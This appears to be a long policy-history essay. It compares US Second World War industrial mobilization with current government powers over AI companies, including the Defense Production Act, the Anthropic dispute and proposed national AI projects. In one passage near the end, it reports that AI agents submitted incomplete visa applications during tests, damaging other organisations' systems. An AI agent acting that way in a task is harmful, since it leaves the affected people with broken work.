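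The threat may have been enough to make companies accept orders in the Second World War, but they also had less reason to refuse, because the government was offering to pay for their factories and repay their costs while the WPB closed down much of their civilian business. The government did not seize Curtiss-Wright when it rejected a government loan for an engine plant in 1940, or DuPont when it left Hanford in 1946. But a manufacturer could not lawfully turn down an ordinary rated order. A company's freedom to refuse therefore depended mostly on whether the government wanted something the company already made.

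### Enforcing labour rulings

After Pearl Harbor, union leaders promised not to strike and employers agreed to settle disputes peacefully. Both sides would accept the decisions of the National War Labor Board, whose members represented labour, employers and the public. But the board could not enforce its rulings. If an employer ignored a ruling and faced no penalty, the union had little reason to keep its promise not to strike.

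The President enforced the board's rulings by seizing plants. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), the Army's official history of its dealings with labour, traces several cases from start to finish. In August 1942, Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over S. A. Woods, a Boston machinery maker, although its workers were not on strike and it was producing shells at full speed. The company had refused to accept a board ruling that, among other things, required union members to remain in the union. Robert Patterson, then Acting Secretary of War, said that neither a company nor a union could be allowed to defy the board.

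Frankfurter's list records no stoppage in about ten of the wartime labour seizures, and nearly all of those ten followed a ruling by the board. Blackman, in a book covering 71 presidential seizures in labour disputes, counts 49 in which the government was enforcing a contested ruling. The government also used seizure against unions. In November 1943 the Army took over leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, that were processing leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods, after workers in a breakaway union ignored an order to end a strike. An Army labour official wrote privately that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". The government's aim was to show that strikers had to obey the board.

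The Army disliked taking over plants and argued that a civilian agency should do it. It usually let the company's own managers run the plant on its behalf. One of Roosevelt's seizure orders directed the Secretary of War to let the managers continue their work as far as possible. This arrangement was easy when the workers were on strike and the company wanted them back, as at North American Aviation in June 1941, where production resumed as soon as the Army arrived.

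Running a seized plant was much harder if the managers were the problem. Air Associates, a small New Jersey maker of aircraft parts, had repeatedly refused to cooperate with federal mediators. The Army Air Forces threatened to cancel its contracts, then found that it could not quickly get the parts anywhere else. The Army seized the plant in October 1941 and pressed the directors to replace the managers, and by the end of December the company had signed a contract with the union. But within three months the company was behind on its orders again, and output improved only after the old managers, who had caused the labour trouble, regained control in April 1942.

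At S. A. Woods the president and vice president held a controlling interest, so the Army could not get the shareholders to replace them. It hired the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton machinery, to run the plants. Later the Army could buy its shells more cheaply elsewhere, but the lumber industry still needed the woodworking machines that Woods also made, and Murray was reluctant to make them without the more profitable shell contracts. Having removed the owners, the Army had to keep the whole business going, so it kept ordering shells from the plant until Germany surrendered. It returned the company to its owners in August 1945.

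### Montgomery Ward

The retailer Montgomery Ward had about 600 stores, 78,000 employees and two fifths of the country's mail-order trade. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, hated unions and the New Deal. In 1942 he refused to accept the contract that the War Labor Board devised for the company's Chicago warehouse until Roosevelt personally ordered him to. When the contract expired, he refused to renew it, and the workers went on strike in April 1944.

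Avery's lawyers argued that a shop was not a war plant, so neither the board nor the President had power over it. But Waxman and Weitzman point out that the company had already promoted itself to the WPB as essential to the war effort and obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings, which gave it special access to scarce goods. Attorney General Francis Biddle cited these ratings when he advised Roosevelt that he could seize the company. Biddle relied on the 1943 Act and also claimed that a wartime President had the power under the Constitution, whatever the statute allowed.

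Roosevelt ordered the seizure on 25 April and gave the job to the Department of Commerce. Two days later Avery refused to leave his office, and two soldiers carried him out. Newspapers across the country printed a photograph of the removal. A Gallup poll found that about 60 per cent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake, and both houses of Congress investigated it. The seizure also had little effect, because Avery could still manage most of the business by telephone. The government gave the company back after two weeks, once the workers had voted to keep their union.

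Avery then refused the union's terms again. After a strike in Detroit that December, the Army took over the company's operations in nine cities, including the Chicago headquarters. Officers seized its records and dismissed store managers who would not cooperate. A district court ruled against the government, and the Army did very little to carry out the board's orders while it waited for the appeal. In June 1945 an appeals court decided, with one judge dissenting, that "production" in the 1943 Act included handling and transporting goods. The government returned the company that October, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without ruling on Biddle's wider claim.

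Avery lost his office twice but kept his company. Most of the union's demands were in force by the time the Army left, but this took two seizures, the second lasting nearly ten months. Montgomery Ward was exceptionally large and stubborn, but it sold ordinary consumer goods. A company with scarce technical staff could have caused far more trouble by working slowly.

### Company executives in government

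The government found it hard to run a company against its managers' wishes, and it also relied on managers from other companies to run its own agencies. Federal agencies had few people who understood steel, machine tools or chemicals. Many of the executives who joined them were "dollar-a-year men", who received a token dollar from the government while their companies kept paying their salaries. Koistinen (1967), in *The “Industrial-Military Complex” in Historical Perspective*, found that businessmen in temporary federal service had also planned and carried out much of the mobilization for the First World War.

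Truman's Senate committee attacked the practice in January 1942. It argued that a man paid by a steel company could hardly forget the company when deciding whether the country needed more steelworks, and that his employer might get useful information even if he made no improper decisions. Nelson replied that he could not staff the WPB any other way, because experienced executives had mortgages and other commitments they could not meet on a government salary. The committee disliked this answer but let him go ahead. The WPB's rules barred these men from making decisions that directly affected their own companies, though an official from a large company could still help the whole industry.

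It is hard to measure how much this changed the agencies' decisions. The three DuPont men on the committee that compared the routes to a bomb did not steer the work towards their company, since the committee ranked gaseous diffusion above plutonium. But DuPont was trying to avoid the plutonium work, so the ranking suited its interests. Executives' knowledge of their own industries made them useful to the agencies but also difficult to supervise.

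### Contracts and antitrust

In March 1942 Roosevelt approved an agreement between the Justice Department and the armed services, under which the Justice Department would postpone antitrust investigations and lawsuits if the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy thought they would interfere with production. That June, Congress let the WPB's chairman approve joint action by companies, which protected them from being charged later under antitrust law for taking it. Competitors sometimes had to share designs or divide orders between them, and without this protection they might have broken the law by doing what the government had asked.

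The agreement delayed antitrust cases without cancelling them. Congress extended the time limits so that the government could sue later, and by 1950 DuPont was facing three suits. The delay still mattered because large companies grew during the war while the government put off asking whether they had become too powerful.

Government buying also favoured them. The Smaller War Plants Corporation, which Congress set up in 1942 to help small manufacturers get war work, counted about $175 billion of prime contracts from June 1940 to September 1944. About two thirds of the total went to 100 companies, and General Motors alone received nearly 8 per cent.

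These figures exaggerate the concentration of the work, because large firms passed part of it to subcontractors. Army and Navy buyers had understandable reasons for choosing large firms. They were in a hurry and had a limited number of officers, and General Motors could supply its own engineers, tools and purchasing staff. But a small firm that worked only as a subcontractor depended on a larger company for its orders, and usually had no direct claim on the government for a plant or for the chance to buy one cheaply after the war.

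The Truman Committee found that large companies could be dishonest or do poor work. It reported in 1941 that the Army had wasted more than $100 million building training camps, partly because it paid builders their costs plus a fee. In 1943 the committee found that Wright Aeronautical had delivered faulty aircraft engines from its plant at Lockland, Ohio. It also found that staff at a steelworks owned by Carnegie-Illinois, part of United States Steel, had faked tests on steel plate, some of it for ships.

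Neither company is on Frankfurter's list of seizures up to January 1944, although the government took Remington Rand's plant that November for poor quality and late deliveries. The government could replace the managers of a small bearings company with naval officers, but it had nobody to put in charge of United States Steel. Investigation and publicity were more realistic ways to discipline a company of that size. The committee could not punish anyone and depended on other officials to act on its findings.

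### Nelson and the armed services

Nelson had let the Army and Navy keep control of their own buying in 1942, but their officials still thought he was too weak. Early in 1943 Patterson and other military officials tried to have Roosevelt replace him with Bernard Baruch, a financier who had run industrial mobilization in the First World War. They also wanted a larger role for Ferdinand Eberstadt, who had designed the Controlled Materials Plan. Roosevelt was ready to appoint Baruch.

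Nelson heard about this and acted first. On 16 February he dismissed Eberstadt, whom he saw as the armed services' man inside the WPB, and put Charles Wilson, formerly president of General Electric, in charge of production. Roosevelt then kept Nelson. The change was a victory for civilian control over the Army, but it also replaced an investment banker with the former head of one of the country's largest war contractors. The Office of War Mobilization, created three months later, further reduced Nelson's authority because it could overrule him.

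The quarrel returned in 1944, when some war contracts were ending and Nelson wanted to let companies with idle workers and machines start making civilian goods. The services feared that workers would leave for peacetime jobs before the fighting was over. Many large manufacturers also opposed the plan, because they were still busy with war orders and small rivals would have reached the civilian market first. Nelson's deputy, Wilson, sided with the services. In August Roosevelt sent Nelson on a mission to China, Wilson resigned, and Julius Krug took over the WPB.

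Nelson's supporters saw this as proof that generals and big business were working together. But the services also had a good argument. The War Production Board later reported that threatened cuts in war contracts had driven away workers whom factories could not quickly replace when demand for munitions rose again that autumn. The Army and the large companies wanted the same decision for different reasons, so the decision alone cannot show which of them influenced Roosevelt.

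### What historians have made of it

Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) emphasises the role of American business, largely through industrialists such as William Knudsen of General Motors and the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser, who applied their knowledge of mass production to ships, tanks and aircraft. Its evidence is what they built and how quickly. In the bomb project, too, company engineers rather than Army officers came up with Chrysler's thin nickel coating and DuPont's spare fuel tubes. But Landon-Lane and Rockoff note that even Herman credits the Controlled Materials Plan with matching raw materials to military orders. Stories about successful companies also do not show how those companies would have done without public money.

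Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* challenges the idea that free enterprise won the war. He describes the state as organiser and financier, and his evidence includes public ownership of factories, military control of buying, limits on profits, and seizures. He traces business leaders' hostility to these measures to the First World War, when they had experienced regulation, seizures and heavy taxes on profits. This explains why companies could depend so heavily on the government and still campaign against it. The government paid for about two thirds of new industrial facilities, which strongly supports Wilson's view.

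Paul Koistinen argues that the military and large companies formed an alliance. He points to executives in government posts, the armed services' control of purchasing and the unequal rewards of the war. According to his figures, as summarised by Gropman, corporate profits after tax and inflation rose by more than 100 per cent at the height of the war, while labour gained 21 per cent, though profits started from a low level after the Depression. Koistinen also argues that the special interests of the services and industry, along with Roosevelt's style of administration, made mobilization inefficient.

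Robert Cuff, another historian, answered that Roosevelt had few options. Private companies had kept their freedom to make decisions through the Depression and both wars, and they expected to be paid for their cooperation. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had made the same point early in the mobilization, writing that a capitalist country has to "let business make money out of the process or business won't work". Cuff relies on the same facts as Koistinen but sees them as concessions needed to get private companies to produce weapons, not as evidence that the military and business had a common plan.

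Wilson rejects the idea that the war produced only an alliance of military and business interests. One reviewer of *Destructive Creation* thought the evidence did not settle the question, partly because the book's extensive detail supports a more complicated account. A simple alliance does not easily explain why the Army seized S. A. Woods and Montgomery Ward to make them accept union terms, or why the government later passed over Alcoa when it sold the aluminium plants it owned. The contracts, the delayed antitrust cases and the fight over civilian production fit Koistinen's account of an alliance better.

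The three historians also disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly explaining different things. Herman's evidence is best on how companies solved production problems, Wilson's on who paid and took the risks, and Koistinen's on who had influence in Washington.

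## The powers the US government now has over AI companies

Roosevelt could decide which orders a factory filled first, ration its metal and seize the plant if the owner refused, under laws that Congress meant to be temporary. Most of these powers ended within a few years of the war. In September 1950, three months into the Korean War, Congress brought several of them back in the Defense Production Act (DPA), which is still the main law that lets a President interfere with a private company's orders. Other laws cover contracts, indemnities and secrecy, and little remains of the power to seize.

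| Wartime instrument | Present counterpart | Known use with AI companies, to early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority ratings and directives | DO and DX ratings under the DPA | A threat against the AI developer Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Allotments of scarce metal | The DPA's allocation power | None |
| Compulsory reports to the WPB | The DPA's power to demand information | A reporting order in 2023, revoked in 2025 |
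| Costs plus a fixed fee | Cost-reimbursement contracts and looser "other transaction" agreements | Agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers in 2025 |
| Indemnity | Public Law 85-804 | None |
| Publicly financed plants | National laboratories, DPA finance, purchases of shares | The Genesis Mission; a tenth of the chip maker Intel |
| Protection from antitrust law | Voluntary agreements under the DPA | None |
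| Secrecy rules | Security clearances and classified contracts | Agreements with eight companies in May 2026 |
| Seizure | Nothing in the DPA since 1953; a narrow power in the draft law | None |

### DO and DX ratings

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the President require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence, and to perform it before its other work. The Commerce Department's rules set two priority ratings for these contracts. A DO order takes priority over unrated orders, and a DX order takes priority over both.

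Suppose a chip maker can deliver 1,000 processors in March and has DX orders for 500, DO orders for 600 and commercial orders for 1,000. The DX customers get their 500 and the DO customers get the other 500. The remaining 100 DO processors are made next, before any commercial orders. If two DO orders conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. The Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary decides which programmes may use DX, the higher rating. This has kept DX scarce, which wartime officials failed to do with the A-1 rating.

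A company with a rated order must put the same rating on its own orders for parts, so the rating still passes down the supply chain. It must charge its usual prices, and the law protects it if another customer sues because the rated order delayed theirs. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The WPB's metal rules set the same maximum penalties, but $10,000 was worth far more then.

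The Pentagon puts a Defense Production Act clause in nearly all eligible contracts, according to The Conference Board, a business research group, and has used Title I of the act for the B-2 bomber, Air Force One and mine-resistant vehicles. The government's clearest power over the AI industry is to put its own orders for processors ahead of commercial ones, because chip makers already sell processors and the law plainly covers goods.

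Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, as the WPB allocated steel. Officials have rarely used this power since the Cold War, though in 2020 the government used it to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet defence needs in any other way. A bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit such control to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days.

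### Finance, joint plans and information

Title III of the DPA lets the government make or guarantee loans, promise to buy a product, or install its own equipment in a private factory. These powers are the closest thing in the Act to the Defense Plant Corporation, though on a much smaller scale. Congress usually appropriated $50 million to $70 million a year for Title III between 2014 and 2020, according to the Conference Board, but it appropriated $10 billion in 2021, during the pandemic.

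Presidents have used these powers for more and more purposes. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises administrations of both parties for subsidising favoured industries with a law written for war. In October 2026 Trump's administration said it would spend $150 million of DPA money on petrol and diesel production. Experts interviewed by CBS News for *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* doubted that this would lower prices much, and one pointed out that American refineries had no spare capacity. Money can pay for a new refinery or chip factory, but neither will produce anything for months or years.

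Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets companies make joint plans, called "voluntary agreements", at the government's request and gives them a defence against antitrust lawsuits. It succeeds a 1942 law that let the WPB's chairman approve joint action by competitors. Before officials can arrange these agreements, the Act requires a finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Trump made that finding, in those words, in a memorandum of 11 June 2026, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The memorandum was about munitions and supply chains, but the same procedure could let AI companies agree on security rules or share scarce computing power.

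The Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests and their large computing clusters. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes the order as the start of treating such models as assets the state is entitled to monitor. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its permanent reporting rule. The order remains the only known case in which a President used the Act to impose a duty on AI developers.

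### A law that keeps expiring

Congress has never made most of the DPA permanent. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, one of them in October and November 2025. A law passed that November revived the Act until 30 January 2026, and the annual defence act then extended it to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Trump signed a stopgap spending law on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The extension in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the DPA's expiry to 11 December 2026.

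If Congress misses that date, officials will lose the powers over priorities, allocation and finance. Four sections have no expiry date, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's paper (2025). They include those on voluntary agreements, foreign investment reviews and protection for companies that obeyed rated orders.

The DPA Modernization Act is the House bill that would limit control of the civilian market. It would also extend the DPA by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Representative Warren Davidson has tried to attach the bill to next year's defence act, in his *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its version of the defence act in July, but the Senate had not debated its own by late October, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).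 Congress may pass another short extension of the DPA.

### The missing power to requisition

The original DPA had seven titles, and Title II let the President requisition property. Congress let it lapse on 30 June 1953, according to Nicastro's (2024) Congressional Research Service testimony to a House committee. The titles on wages, prices and labour disputes had lapsed two months earlier.

The Act therefore gives the President no power to take over a company, replace its managers or confiscate its models. If a company refuses a rated order, the government can prosecute the people responsible or ask a court to enforce the order, but it cannot send in the Army as it did at S. A. Woods.

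A President cannot easily fill this gap on his own authority either. When a strike threatened steel production in April 1952, Harry Truman seized the country's main steel mills without relying on any statute. His lawyers considered Title II, which was still in force, too slow. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, and the companies got their mills back.

Section 18 of the draft law that Congress passed in 1948 descends directly from the wartime seizure law and is still in force. It lets the President order articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses the order. The section suits shells much better than AI, because a company could argue that access to a model running in a data centre is a service, not an article. The government would have to win that argument before the seizure was legally secure.

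### Contracts and shares

A company that wants government money can still sign a contract like Union Carbide's. Federal rules allow cost-reimbursement contracts when officials cannot estimate costs well enough to set a fixed price, but Congress still bans fees set as a percentage of actual costs. The fixed fee can be up to 15 per cent of estimated cost for research and 10 per cent for most other work, compared with 7 per cent under Roosevelt's order. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, preserves his other contracting powers. Agencies use it to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks, and an AI company could ask for this protection, as DuPont had.

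The Pentagon often prefers to buy new technology through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the ordinary purchasing rules. In mid-2025 it made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Pentagon agreed with eight companies in May 2026 to put their AI on its classified networks. These companies were free to refuse, as DuPont was in 1942.

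The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, comes closest to the wartime project in its language. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

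Genesis relies on the department's national laboratories, including the one at Oak Ridge that grew out of X-10. The government owns most of these laboratories and contractors run them. The order instructs officials to work with private companies through partnerships but does not compel companies to join. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. Unlike Groves, the officials in charge cannot tell these companies which model to build or when to finish it.

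The government has also bought shares. In August 2025 it took 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had promised the company but not yet paid. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5 per cent cheaply if Intel stopped owning a majority of its chip factories, which gives the company a reason to keep them. Otherwise the stake is mainly financial, and it gives officials less say over Intel's factories than the Defense Plant Corporation had over a plant it owned.

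On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders had argued for something similar days earlier. When the government bought its stake in Intel, the company's managers agreed to sell, and the money came from a law about chip factories. To buy a stake in an AI developer, officials would need either a willing seller and another source of funds, or a new law. By early November the remark had not led to any purchase.

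### The threat against Anthropic

The Cairo Review traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to drop its limits. If it refused, the government could cancel its contract and label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it comply. Amodei refused on 26 February. He called the last two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to national security.

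Hegseth did not invoke the DPA. When the deadline passed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another law.

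The government therefore used its power as a customer, which was legally doubtful in this form but did not require it to run a company. Many other companies could sell it AI, whereas in 1941 the Army Air Forces had no quick substitute for Air Associates' parts. A boycott is a weak threat, though, when the buyer needs the product. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If those reports are right, at least one agency wanted the technology enough to use it within months of the boycott.

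### Could a rated order change a model?

The threat never became an order, so no court had to decide how far the DPA reaches. That probably depends on what the government asks for.

The government's position is strongest when it wants to buy something the company already sells. If a developer offers its model to banks, the Pentagon can reasonably argue that a rated order requires the developer to serve the Pentagon before other customers.

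The government's power to order the same model without the developer's limits on use is more doubtful. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms. Officials could have replied that the rule covered matters such as price and payment, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations.

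The hardest case is an order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests. A company may reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and a developer could say that it does not sell the altered model. The government could reply that the Defense Production Act covers anyone the President finds "capable" of performing the contract. In March 2020 Trump ordered officials to use the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which the company had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them, so the order did not test whether the government could force an unwilling company to create a new product.

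The Commerce Department could also rewrite its rules, so the main obstacle is the wording of the Act. Title I mostly governs which orders a company must fill first, and a court might decide that Congress would have said so more clearly if it had meant to let officials redesign a product. Developers could also argue that choosing how a model responds is speech, so the First Amendment protects them from being forced to change it. The government would answer that it was buying a tool and that courts usually defer to the President on military needs.

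Even if the government won, it would face the same problem Groves had with DuPont. It could order engineers to retrain a model, but it would struggle to prove that they had not done their best.

### Voluntary access, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The arrangements that followed were mostly voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers can give the government access to a new model 30 days before release. The Cairo Review points out that the order rejects any system of licences, but adds that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access regardless of the order's terms.

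In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models, arguing that Congress needed to see it before writing laws.

The government had already gone beyond voluntary review at least once. That summer it ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because it believed users could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify the restriction. According to the Cairo Review, officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies seem to have improvised the decision, and it was unclear who had the authority to make it. By contrast, a company facing a rated order could look up the rule and appeal.

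On 29 September Trump announced an executive order and an industry accord, and the vice-president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*; "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The participating companies agreed to voluntary safety principles (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". No report has described it as a voluntary agreement under the DPA, so the companies probably cannot rely on the Act's antitrust defence if they use the accord to coordinate.

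Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to make recommendations, so its deadline would be 1 February 2027 if the count began on 4 October. The DPA will have expired by then unless Congress extends it again.

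Like the Advisory Commission of 1940, the Force has an advisory role. It has no known legal power of its own over companies, but some of its members' agencies do. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, and the Pentagon can place rated orders.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the President's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports.

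Clayton's language has been firmer than the accord's. MeriTalk reports that, after Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, Clayton said officials had immediately told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems. He also said the Force was considering mandatory incident reports. For now, the instruction to Anthropic is a demand backed by the prospect of regulation. Mandatory reports would need a legal basis, such as a new law or the information power that Biden used.

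The Justice Department can act against companies that break existing laws. Its prosecutors can charge a company with a crime, but they cannot tell it what to build. On 5 November the department announced a separate task force on foreign interference and fraud involving AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

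## Whether chip, cloud and lab companies could be directed in the same way

The Super Intelligence Force can only advise, and no official has yet made several AI companies build one system together. Some writers expect or want the government to do this, usually with the Manhattan Project as their example. They have in mind companies in three layers of the industry: labs that develop models, cloud companies and chip companies.

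### A merger, a contract or many small steps

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed, made the best-known forecast in June 2024, in the section of *Situational Awareness* titled "IV. The Project". He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be in charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

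Aschenbrenner did not think the government had to own the labs. He expected them to agree to merge, more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). The labs and the big cloud companies would work with the government through a joint venture, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. He argued that startups could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command a weapon like advanced AI, and that competing labs would rush decisions about safety. He admitted he was not confident a government project would make those decisions well.

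Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems at least as good as people in every kind of thinking. The commission asked Congress for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the top priority rating, DX, on the goods they need. Neither measure would change who owned the companies.

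Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI on how such a project might work. They considered whether the government should nationalize the labs or put them under contract, but were most worried about security. They concluded that the project would need a new data centre with security designed in from the start, because existing ones contain Chinese-made parts that spies or saboteurs could exploit.

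Others expect the government to gain control gradually. The Cairo Review describes a likely sequence in which officials first demand information, then set conditions on training and release, and then bring labs into classified work and direct some of their computing power. Officials would consider taking over a lab only if all this failed or a crisis struck. On this view, the government can get what it wants, such as early access or a veto over a release, without owning a company, and ownership would bring years of dispute over compensation, patents and liability. This forecast fits the events of 2025 and 2026 much better than Aschenbrenner's forecast of a merger, though his deadline has not yet passed.

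By contrast, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for the government to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take the AI companies without paying their owners. But the DPA no longer allows requisition, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes. His plan would need a new law and probably a Supreme Court that interprets the Constitution differently.

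### Objections to the comparison

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misdirecting AI policy, but she accepts part of the analogy because both technologies give one person too much power. The President alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

She also points out that a bomb does damage when its owner uses it, but a model can do damage when strangers use it after its release. The government controlled the bomb by owning the plants and the material. Directing how companies build a model would not determine who could use it afterwards, so officials would also have to control access.

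Gibbons concludes that the government needs time to deal with the risks of advanced AI, while the Commission wants a programme for "racing" to AGI. Gibbons's point about sole authority is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal to take control away from chief executives, because a government project that answered only to the President would still leave the decision with one person. Harris and Harris similarly ask for checks that stop any person or group from using the technology alone.

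Other critics stress that AI is already a private business. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, notes that private companies have the people, intellectual property and investment, and are already competing to build the technology. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly. These are good arguments against a government monopoly but weaker ones against state direction, because in 1940 the skills and factories the government needed also belonged to private companies.

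The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) warned against a similar comparison in energy policy, because new energy technology has to succeed commercially, which was never a goal of the bomb project. The same objection applies to AI companies as long as they depend on selling products, but not to a secret model with one military user.

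### An order for 100,000 processors

Suppose the Pentagon hires a lab to train a secret model and gives the contract a DX rating. The lab needs 100,000 processors but has no data centre, so it orders the computing power from a cloud company and puts the same rating on its order.

The cloud company is American and already sells computing power, so the rating binds it. It could fill the order fastest by moving other customers off processors that are already running. The Manhattan District similarly searched for used machine tools, but it looked for tools that other owners could spare. The cloud company's processors are probably busy, so other customers would have to wait or use less.

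The data centre needs electricity as well as processors. Based on figures in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors would draw about 140 megawatts, including cooling. American power companies supply that electricity, so US officials could give the project priority, as the WPB did for Hanford. Berg and Ho also suggest that officials could use the DPA to requisition electricity from nearby plants. That is doubtful now that the Act's requisition authority has lapsed, though officials might use its allocation authority instead.

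If the cloud company has to buy new processors, it passes the rating on to a chip designer such as Nvidia. If the designer ships 500,000 processors a month, the project's order would take the first six days of output, and everyone else would wait six days longer. This works because the designer already makes what the government wants and has its headquarters in the United States.

The designer, however, has its processors made by a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Harris and Harris write that this work and the packaging, which joins the finished chips together, happen largely in Taiwan. American law does not oblige a Taiwanese company to put an American order first in its Taiwanese factories, so there the rating is only a request. The designer can use factory time it has already booked, offer more money, or have the US government ask Taiwan's government for help.

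Memory chips raise the same problem. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed them data very quickly. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), reports that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. They also supply about 70 per cent of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Suppose an order for 100,000 processors needs eight stacks for each, or 800,000 in all. If American plants can supply only 200,000 stacks in time and the Korean companies will not move the order forward, the designer can finish only 25,000 processors, whatever the order's priority rating.

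US officials can therefore decide who gets the processors that companies have already arranged to make, but they cannot make foreign factories produce more. That may not matter for an order of 100,000 processors, which is less than half a per cent of the 27 million H100 equivalents that Berg and Ho estimated a national project could assemble by the end of 2027. The limit would matter much more to a project that needed most of the supply or needed it to grow faster.

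Such a project is also most likely in a crisis, which could make the chip supply worse. Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan might both prompt a national project and cut off its chips. The closest wartime parallel is rubber. After Japan cut off supplies from south-east Asia, priority ratings could not replace the lost natural rubber, so the government built synthetic rubber plants. It could build chip factories too, but Harris and Harris expect moving these supply chains to the United States to take years.

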